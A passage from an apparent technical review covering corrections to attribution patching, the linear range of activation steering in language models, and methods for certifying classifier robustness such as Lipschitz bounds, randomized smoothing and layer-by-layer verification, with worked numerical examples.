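On factual prompts, the correction removed less than a tenth of the error in all three models. Adding steps hardly helped, although the cubic term should shrink quickly as their number grows. The score may curve too sharply for five steps to approximate, or some of the error may have another source. *Integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over many points on the same line and becomes exact in the limit, was similarly inaccurate. With ten points, it left an error of 40.57 per cent on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, compared with 40.66 per cent after five correction steps.

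The choice of measure also matters. For the median head of Pythia-410M, again on 55 prompts, one correction step reduced the error from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent. The typical head therefore has a small error that is easy to correct, but the few heads with large effects, which researchers most want to find, keep most of their error. For neurons patched after their activation function, the improvement was only 2 to 7 per cent, but their median error was already low, at 4 to 6 per cent.

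Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated names. Patching it changes the score by 0.765, the seventh-largest effect among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404, just over half the true value, and the rank to 12th. A researcher who followed up only the top 15 heads would find this head only after the correction.

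Zhang and Wang limit their formal result to one component, one input and one line between two activations. Patching two components together adds an interaction between them, δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, which the separate corrections omit. The shortcut they describe for large models computes the corrections for all components from one joint product, which can include these interactions in a component's correction even though they are absent when that component is patched alone.

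### Correcting with a few exact measurements

An alternative is to measure some of the errors and infer the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many components have errors of the same sign. Their method works on one layer at a time:

1. Estimate all the effects by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate, and patch a few from each group exactly.
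3. Take the median error of this sample and add it to every estimate that has not been checked.
4. Spend the rest of the budget, 256 measurements in all, on patching the components with the largest estimates.

The obvious alternative is to skip the sample and use all the computing time to check the largest estimates. Compared with that, the method lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24 per cent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative, because the largest components have unusual errors. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from those components instead, the method's error rose in eight of nine settings.

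Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. If attribution patching usually underestimates a head's effect by the same amount, measuring the effect on a few prompts is enough to correct the estimated average over thousands of others. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models, which suggests that much of the error on factual prompts is systematic. The result doesn't contradict the Hessian correction's poor performance on individual factual prompts, because it concerns averages.

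On the names task, however, this correction raised the error of the averages in Qwen2.5-7B by 52 per cent. The measurements came mostly from prompts on which a head had a large estimate, and the head's error on those prompts was probably not typical of its error on the others. On a third task, matching verbs to their subjects, Zhang and colleagues could not establish any gain for the averages.

### Steering and its linear range

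In activation steering, researchers change an activation in order to change the model's behaviour. They collect the residual stream on examples that show some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and on examples that show the opposite. The difference between the two averages is a vector v. While the model writes its answer, they add a multiple of it to the residual stream h:

h ← h + αv

α is the steering strength. A common explanation of why steering works is that v represents a concept, so adding more of v gives proportionally more of the concept.

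How far does that proportionality extend? *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post of May 2026 on the forum LessWrong, derives a radius from three numbers: the slope s of the model's loss along v, its second derivative c and its third derivative q. The linear term of the Taylor series is sα. The radius is the strength at which the quadratic and cubic terms, added without regard to sign, reach a fraction τ of it:

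|c|α²/2 + |q|α³/6 = τ|s|α

Dividing by α and solving the quadratic gives

α = 2τ|s| / ( |c|/2 + √(c²/4 + 2τ|s||q|/3) )

The post uses τ = 0.5 by default. The formula ignores all terms beyond the cubic, so the radius is an estimate and not a bound, as the post notes. In the smoothed example network at x = 0, the third derivative is about −164 and the radius is 0.064. At that distance, the true change differs from the linear prediction by about 90 per cent of that prediction, well above the intended 50 per cent.

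The study compared the formula with measured responses in eight small language models, using 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions. The correlation between the predicted and measured radius was between 0.49 and 0.80 among cases where the measurement gave a clear answer. At the usual strength of α = 1, the response was outside the linear range for most inputs. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the median share of inputs that failed the linearity test was 92 per cent, and the lowest was 52 per cent.

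Attribution patching was also inaccurate at α = 1, where it captured only 23 to 47 per cent of the true effect in three model families. Zhang and Wang found similarly large errors for the residual stream, with medians of 42 per cent in GPT-2 and 45 per cent in Pythia-410M, about ten times those for single heads.

The 92 per cent figure needs some caution because the post appears to have no paper version or independent replication. A strength of 1 also represents different amounts of steering across methods and layers, because the length of v varies. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the residual stream.

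Theory supports the general finding, though not the exact numbers. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified model in which steering changes the score of each token z by exactly αm(z), where m(z) measures how strongly the token goes with the target concept. The probabilities still do not change in proportion to α, because they have to add up to 1. The probability of z is proportional to its original value times e^(αm(z)), so it rises only while m(z) is above the average of m over the current probabilities. Steering raises that average, so most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely.

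Suppose three tokens have m = 2, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 1, 9 and 90 per cent. The second token's probability rises to 32 per cent at a steering strength of α = 2.25, then falls below 6 per cent by α = 5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that tokens belonging to the target concept peak later than the others, so there is a range of strengths where steering favours the concept before a few tokens take all the probability. They checked their predictions on eleven language models.

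### When a push beyond the radius works

The LessWrong author also tried using the radius to set the steering strength, and reports that this failed on an unlearning benchmark, where the aim is to make a model forget dangerous knowledge without losing its general abilities. The standard method, which pushes along ten directions with one large, fixed strength, removed the knowledge and kept general ability above the required minimum. Replacing the fixed strength with the radius removed less of the knowledge and lowered general ability below the minimum at every tolerance the author tried.

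The steering strength that worked was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the strictest. Still larger strengths, from 25 to 430 times the radius, damaged general ability too much. Useful steering therefore had an upper limit, but the limit was well outside the linear range. The post does not explain why the gentler push harmed general ability more than the standard one.

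Steering can therefore work even when the linear explanation of it fails. Researchers can test directly, at any strength, whether a push changes the model's behaviour as intended. Outside the radius, though, they can no longer explain the result by saying that the output changes in proportion to the amount of the concept they added. The post recommends that steering papers report the radius beside the strength they used, so that readers can tell whether that explanation can still apply.

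In a second test, the author steered a chat model towards traits such as sycophancy. Strengths based on the radius beat the strongest fixed strength on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The count fell to 29 when the steered model judged its own answers, and to 21, less than half, when a smaller outside model judged them. These results are weak support for using the radius to choose a strength, especially since the comparison was with the strongest fixed strength.

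Raj defines the usable range without any reference to linearity. He steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, with strengths from −2 to 2. For each behaviour and direction, he chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy on three standard tests within a budget, allowing for statistical error. He then fixed the strength and repeated the tests on new questions. The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two rounds. The limits on lost accuracy carried over less reliably:

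| Allowed loss of accuracy | Non-zero settings that passed both the behaviour and accuracy tests |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

Even settings that stayed within the budget sometimes damaged abilities that the three tests did not cover, and some of these settings had less effect when the model wrote freely than when it chose between two answers.

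## Guarantees from a bound on how fast the output can change

CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope in a region, from a sample of gradients, so its radius is not a guarantee. To guarantee a radius, researchers either calculate an upper bound on L from the weights or design the classifier so that they know L before training.

### From a constant to a radius

Let s(x) be the list of a network's scores, and suppose that L limits how far the whole list can move in the ℓ2 norm:

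‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

Then no change shorter than

f(x) / (√2 L)

alters the decision, a result that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, make the centre of their tutorial. The proof takes a few lines. Write Δ for the change in the list of scores. The lead of the predicted class c over a rival j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j, which is the dot product of Δ with a list that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That list has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead changes by at most √2‖Δ‖₂, and so by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. Every lead starts at f(x) or more, so none can reach zero while √2 L‖δ‖₂ is below f(x).

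The √2 covers the case where the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. If L is a constant for the margin itself, only one number changes, so the radius is f(x)/L, as in CLEVER's formula. In other norms, the factor for a list of scores is 2^(1/q), where q is the exponent of the dual norm. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because each of the two scores can change by the full Lε.

In the example network, the two scores have slopes of 0.5 and 10 to the right of x = 0.1. The list of scores therefore has a constant of √(0.5² + 10²) ≈ 10.01, which guarantees a radius of 1/(√2 × 10.01), or 0.071, at x = 0. But the two scores rise together, so the margin never falls by more than 9.5 per unit of x. Using the margin's constant instead guarantees a radius of 1/9.5, or 0.105.

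A constant that holds for every input has to be calculated only once. After that, finding the radius for a new input takes one forward pass to get the margin, then one division.

### Calculating L from the weights

The Lipschitz constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants. The constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, or largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on L for the whole network.

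The first layer of the example network is a column of two ones, with norm √2. The output layer is the row (0.5, −10), with norm 10.01, so the product of the two norms is 14.16.

| Constant for the margin | L | Guaranteed radius at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 14.16 | 0.071 |
| Exact constant | 9.5 | 0.105 |
| True distance to the boundary | | 0.2105 |

The product is too large because the two layers stretch different directions the most. The first layer changes both neurons equally, whereas the output layer responds most strongly to a change almost entirely in the second neuron. These overestimates multiply with depth, so if each of 20 layers made the bound 1.5 times too large, the product would be more than 3,000 times too large. Calculating the Lipschitz constant exactly is rarely an option, since Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*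 that this is NP-hard for fully connected and convolutional networks.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports Lipschitz bounds between about 52,500 and 195,600 for versions of an 18-layer ImageNet network. Even with the smallest of these as the Lipschitz constant for the scores, a margin of 10 would guarantee an unchanged prediction only within a radius of about 0.00013.

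Ordinary networks would have small guaranteed radii even if the bound were calculated more accurately, because their outputs really do change quickly. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of a 56-layer network while moving from one CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of around 146. No valid method can guarantee a larger radius than that distance for that image.

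### When the calculated constant is too small

Some software calculates the norm of a matrix by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 10 has a norm of 10 but stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of only 7.08. If the method stopped at that estimate, every radius would be 41 per cent too large. Brau and colleagues suggest Gram iteration as a remedy, because it approaches the norm from above.

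Such faults can make a certificate worthless. Tobler and colleagues, whose work the tutorial describes, found exploitable errors in the reference code of a well-known Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but harmful changes within that radius existed for more images than the code had left uncertified.

Rounding causes a further problem, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers but a deployed network rounds at every step. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the network's weights can make the certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. Rounding turns the network into a step function, which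 has no Lipschitz constant, so Murray uses the exact network's constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. The margin must be large enough to cover both the change allowed by that constant and the rounding error.

### Constants for one region

A network's output may change fastest far from the input we care about. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko proved a guarantee in which L bounds the rate of change only within a ball around x₀, so the guaranteed distance cannot exceed the ball's radius. CLEVER approximates this guarantee.

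In the example network, bounding the slope only within a ball around the input gains nothing at x = 0. A ball of radius 0.1 excludes the steep section but limits the guaranteed radius to 0.1, and any larger ball includes the slope of 9.5, which limits the radius to 0.105. At x = −0.5, where the margin is 0.75, the constant for all inputs guarantees a radius of only 0.079. The slope never exceeds 0.5 within a ball of radius 0.6 around that input, so the local bound extends the guarantee to the full 0.6. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.7105.

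Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, narrow the definition of the local constant further by comparing each point of the ball only with x₀, not with every other point. In the ball of radius 0.2 around x = 0, the margin falls from 1 to 0.1, so this constant is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. This proves the guarantee for radius 0.2, because 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.1 is positive. But calculating the constant exactly requires finding the worst point in the ball, which is the original problem.

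Avant and Morgansen calculate an upper bound layer by layer instead. If a ReLU receives y₀ at the original input and at most ȳ elsewhere in the ball, its local constant is

[ReLU(ȳ) − ReLU(y₀)] / (ȳ − y₀)

For a radius of 0.2, the second neuron of the example network has y₀ = −0.1 and ȳ = 0.1, so its constant is 0.5 instead of 1. A neuron that stays off throughout the ball has a constant of zero, and the method removes its weights from the next layer.

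Up to a radius of 0.1, this removes the weight of −10 and leaves a constant of 0.5, so the guarantee holds. Just beyond 0.1, the weight has to be included again and the product jumps to 10.01. The bound then allows the margin to fall by 1.001, which is more than its value of 1. The method therefore guarantees a radius of 0.1, compared with 0.071 from the product of the full norms. Avant and Morgansen report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than that product on large image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG-16.

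### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Designers can build a network so that its output cannot change too fast for a useful guarantee. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most of these designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every singular value of such a matrix is 1, so the product of the matrices' norms equals the norm of their product.

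There are several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. The earliest adds a penalty to the loss,

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero only if W is orthogonal. Training rarely brings the penalty all the way to zero, so the constant is only close to 1.

Another way is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use the matrix exponential W = exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights. The matrix θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is its negative, and the exponential of any such matrix is orthogonal. In two dimensions, W is a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ. W stays orthogonal however the optimiser changes θ, so the layer always has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

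The third way keeps W itself orthogonal by making each training step a small rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses it to train classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters. Because each rotation is small, the first few terms of the series for the matrix exponential are accurate enough. The errors would still accumulate, so at the end of every epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

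A classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with a convolution. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the whole image, possibly reversing the sign of every pixel value. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

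### Why the constant alone isn't enough

We could give the example network a constant of 1 by dividing its margin by 9.5. The margin at x = 0 would then be 0.105, and so would the guaranteed radius, exactly as before. Training has to produce large margins under the constraint. A simple loss for this purpose is

max( 0 , √2 L ε − lead of the correct class )

which is zero only when the network classifies the image correctly and the guarantee reaches ε.

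The ideal margin would equal the distance to the decision boundary. For the example network, this margin is 0.2105 − x. It gives the same decision as the network at every input and has a slope of −1 everywhere, so at x = 0 it guarantees the full distance of 0.2105. Brau and colleagues call classifiers with such a margin signed distance classifiers.

A constraint on the slope also limits what a network can learn. A stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value |x| without losing some of the slope, because a ReLU discards the negative half of its input. Hu and colleagues avoid this by applying the absolute value itself to three quarters of the channels. Other designs sort neuron values within small groups, or add each layer's input to its output. Theorems show that both kinds can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but so far they do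 not cover functions with several outputs.

### How many images can have a guarantee

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. Hu and colleagues compared their networks with earlier ones, including AOL from 2022 and BRONet from 2025. These are figures for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, in per cent:

| Network | Generated training images | Unaltered images | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
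|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra training images from a generative model help at every radius. The larger network improves on BRONet by 5.5 points on unaltered images but by only 1.3 points at a radius of 108/255. Even a radius of 108/255, about 0.42, is smaller than the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

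On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255 and an accuracy of 57.0 per cent on unaltered images. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, reached a certified accuracy of 40.7 per cent at the same radius, using generated images in training that this LipNeXt did not use. LipNeXt's lead is small for a network more than 20 times the size. At a radius of 1, a second LipNeXt reached 22.4 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the earlier LiResNet.

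Hu and colleagues found that larger networks kept improving, but width helped more than depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, while going from 64 to 128 layers lowered it slightly, from 26.9 to 26.8. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

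### Why attention has no finite constant

None of the networks above is a transformer, because attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant. In its simplest form, with one number per token, the output for the first token is a weighted average of all the tokens:

output₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, with each w_j proportional to exp(a x₁x_j)

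The constant a comes from the learned weights. The first token appears in both the average and the weights, and its presence in the weights causes the trouble.

Set a = 1 and take three tokens with values 0, t and −t. Since x₁ is zero, all the weights are equal and the output is zero. If x₁ rises slightly, weight moves from −t to t, and the shift gets faster as t grows. The slope of the output with respect to x₁ is

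(1 + 2t²) / 3

which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Kim and colleagues proved the general result in this way. The slope contains the variance of the tokens, and nothing limits that variance if the inputs are unbounded.

On a bounded set of inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model's inputs are bounded because its vocabulary is finite. However, the constant may be too large to be useful. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests using this dependence to keep attention smooth, by keeping the inputs close together.

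The other option is to change attention itself. Kim and colleagues replaced the product x₁x_j in the exponent with −(x₁ − x_j)², so that distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example with three tokens, the slope is then about 1 for both t = 10 and t = 100. They proved a bound that holds for all inputs when attention has this change and also uses the same matrix for both roles that a token plays in the comparison. In the ℓ2 norm, the bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N log N.

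More recent work makes every part of the transformer Lipschitz. LipsFormer compares tokens by the angle between them and also replaces layer normalisation, which rescales each token and becomes arbitrarily steep when the token's entries are nearly equal. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) build each block as a small step downhill on some function, which limits its Lipschitz constant. They prove that such transformers can approximate any function in a suitable Lipschitz class, with guarantees that do not depend on the number of tokens.

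This shows that the constraint need not make transformers too weak, but the theorem doesn't produce a trained model with useful radii. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, a small change also has to be defined. One certifier they describe measures the radius as a number of edits to the text.

### Randomized smoothing

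Randomized smoothing does not require a bound on how fast the network's own output can change. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the input, classify many noisy copies with the network, called the base classifier, and return the most common class. This procedure defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it barely changes each class's share of the votes.

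Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p, which is more than one half. The radius depends on how far the probability of A can fall when an attacker moves the input by δ. We know only p about the base classifier, so we have to assume the worst classifier with that p.

The worst classifier returns A exactly where the move reduces the density of noisy copies the most. The ratio of the new density to the old depends only on the position along δ and rises in that direction. So the worst region for A is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the region to have probability p, the boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of x. After the move, it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ in front, and the probability of A is

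Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With more classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it also holds for networks with attention.

In the example network at x = 0, with σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of the input gets class A if it lands below 0.2105. This boundary is 2.105 standard deviations from x, so p = Φ(2.105) = 0.982 and the radius is 0.1 × 2.105 = 0.2105. The radius is exact because class A fills one side of a single boundary, which is the worst case the proof assumes.

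The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. If p(x) is the probability of A at input x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by 1/σ gives σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) again. In the example, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) = (0.2105 − x)/0.1, which is linear in x, so smoothing has turned the bent margin into ten times the distance to the boundary.

### What the vote guarantees

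The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier can be much less robust. Suppose the example network also returned class B for inputs between 0.05 and 0.051. The base network would then fail at a distance of 0.05. But only 0.35 per cent of the noisy copies would fall in that interval, lowering p to 0.979 and the guaranteed radius to 0.203. The smoothed classifier would still return A at x = 0.0505, by a wide margin.

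Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues use a small first sample to guess the winning class, then a larger one to find a lower confidence bound on p, which they put into the formula. With a few thousand noisy copies in the example, a bound of 0.975 would be typical, and the radius would be 0.1 × 1.96, or 0.196. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, so the procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a radius that is too large. That risk comes from an unlucky sample, so an attacker cannot increase it by searching harder.

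The sample also limits the largest radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. Certifying a larger one takes stronger noise or many more copies, and stronger noise makes the images harder to classify. The trade-off is clear in the 2019 results on ImageNet, which Cohen and colleagues measured on 500 images:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
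|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

At a radius of 1, this is well above the 22.4 per cent that the largest LipNeXt reached seven years later. But certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while a Lipschitz network needs only a single forward pass. Predicting a class without a radius takes far fewer copies, but the procedure then abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly tied and the classifier often abstains.

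Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate is too much where security is critical. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but Tobler and Murray found false certificates that show a deterministic proof can also fail when implemented in software. Smoothing needs careful implementation too, because its stated confidence covers only sampling error.

Later work mostly improves the base classifier. The theorem allows any base classifier, so the classifier can include a step that removes noise before the image reaches the network, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls denoised smoothing. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, do this very well, but their output differs slightly from real photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this difference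 and reports gains on CIFAR-10 of 2.7 per cent at radius 0.75 and 3.8 per cent at radius 1. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify only small changes, and it still lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing is much less suited to ℓ∞ budgets. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius cannot be improved from the class probabilities alone. For any longer change, some base classifier with the same probabilities would make the vote go wrong. The guarantee therefore covers an ℓ2 ball and nothing outside it. An ℓ∞ change of ε can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

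R / √d

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255, and the usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, and the same budget requires a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Accuracy on unaltered images had already fallen to 44 per cent at a σ of 1. The same conversion applies to Lipschitz certificates in the ℓ2 norm, so LipNeXt's radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.65/255.

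Higher resolution doesn't always shrink the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. If we enlarge an image from 56 to 224 pixels per side by copying pixels, each original pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging over the block reduces the noise by a factor of 4, so σ and R can both be 4 times as large. √d is also 4 times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

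Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ1 changes, researchers use Laplace or uniform noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2 per cent for the best earlier method in its comparison. It also reports certifying images almost ten times faster. The method avoids most of the sampling by passing the noise through a locally linearised version of the network. Unlike the original theorem, it relies on an approximation, so the much larger radii are guarantees only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

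## Guarantees by bounding the network layer by layer

A Lipschitz certificate reduces the whole network to one number. Other verifiers keep more detail by starting from the ball around x₀ and working through the layers, computing for each neuron a range that contains every value it can take over the ball. If the range for the margin lies entirely above zero, the ball guarantee holds. The computed range can be wider than the true one but never narrower, so the proof is sound, at least in exact arithmetic.

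### Interval propagation

The simplest range is an interval with a lower and an upper value. The lower value of a weighted sum uses the lower value of every input with a positive weight and the upper value of every input with a negative weight. The upper value uses the opposite ends. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so the ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

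For the example network at x = 0, with a perturbation budget of 0.2, the steps are:

| Quantity | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(x + 1) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| x − 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| f(x) | 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.5 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.1 |

The lower value is negative, so the proof fails, although the true minimum of the margin in this ball is 0.1. For any budget ε between 0.1 and 1, the lower value is

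0.5 + 0.5(1 − ε) − 10(ε − 0.1) = 2 − 10.5ε

which is positive for ε below 0.1905. The radius falls short of 0.2105 because the calculation combines the first neuron's value at the left end of the ball with the second neuron's value at the right end. No single input produces both.

Interval propagation takes little more computation than two forward passes, but the intervals widen quickly with depth. Suppose a layer has 250 inputs and random weights of typical size 1/√250. The absolute weights of one neuron add up to about 12.6, so input intervals of width 1 become output intervals of width 12.6. Even if the ReLUs halved every interval, seven such layers would widen them by a factor of almost 400,000. The real outputs change far less, because contributions with opposite signs mostly cancel.

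### Linear relaxation

An interval does not record which input produces which value. Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each neuron with straight lines. A neuron that cannot switch anywhere in the ball is already linear. If its input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the neuron is undecided, and the verifier uses two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

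The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the kink and can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the example at ε = 0.2, the first neuron is always active. The second has l = −0.3 and u = 0.1, so its upper line is 0.25(z + 0.3). Since z = x − 0.1, this equals 0.25x + 0.05. The neuron has a weight of −10, so its upper line gives a lower bound on the margin:

f(x) ≥ 1 + 0.5x − 10(0.25x + 0.05) = 0.5 − 2x

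The lowest value of this line in the ball is 0.1, at x = 0.2, which is the true minimum. For any ε above about 0.11, the same steps give a minimum of 2 − 9.5ε. The method therefore guarantees robustness at every radius below 0.2105, the true distance to the boundary.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the margin and replaces neurons by lines, one layer at a time, until only the input remains. The result has the form f(x) ≥ a·x + b, and its minimum over the ball is

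a·x₀ + b − ε × (dual norm of a)

This has the same form as the first-order formula, but the gradient describes the network only at x₀, whereas the linear function a·x + b lies below the margin throughout the ball.

The lower slope α matters when an undecided neuron has a positive weight. At x₀ = −0.5 with a radius of 0.7, both neurons of the example network are undecided. Setting α = 0 for the first neuron gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, so the proof fails, while α = 1 gives 0.1, which is again exact. The verifier α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. A poor search may fail to prove robustness, but it cannot produce a false proof, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

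### Why the lines usually leave a gap

The relaxation was exact here because its lines touch the ReLUs at the ends of their ranges and the worst input was at an end of the ball. In a network with thousands of inputs and neurons, the worst input seldom puts every undecided neuron at an end of its range.

The method also relaxes each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of −1. Linear relaxation gives −0.5 at best, because it allows one neuron to take the value on its lower line while the other takes the value on its upper line. These errors widen the ranges in later layers, which leaves more neurons undecided and makes their lines looser.

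Relaxations that need more computation consider several neurons jointly, or use semidefinite programming, which adds constraints on products of neuron values. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026), a linear method certified 14 per cent of the images and a semidefinite method 22 per cent. Running the linear method first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining images certified 36 per cent, and took 72 minutes instead of 156. An attack showed that at most 48 per cent could be robust, so 12 per cent remained undecided.

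The two methods' shares add up to exactly 36, so they apparently certified no image in common. This is odd because the semidefinite method is supposed to be tighter, but Maleki and colleagues explain that it often failed to converge. The gain therefore seems to come largely from these convergence failures, and a more reliable semidefinite solver might have certified most of these images on its own.

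### Branch and bound

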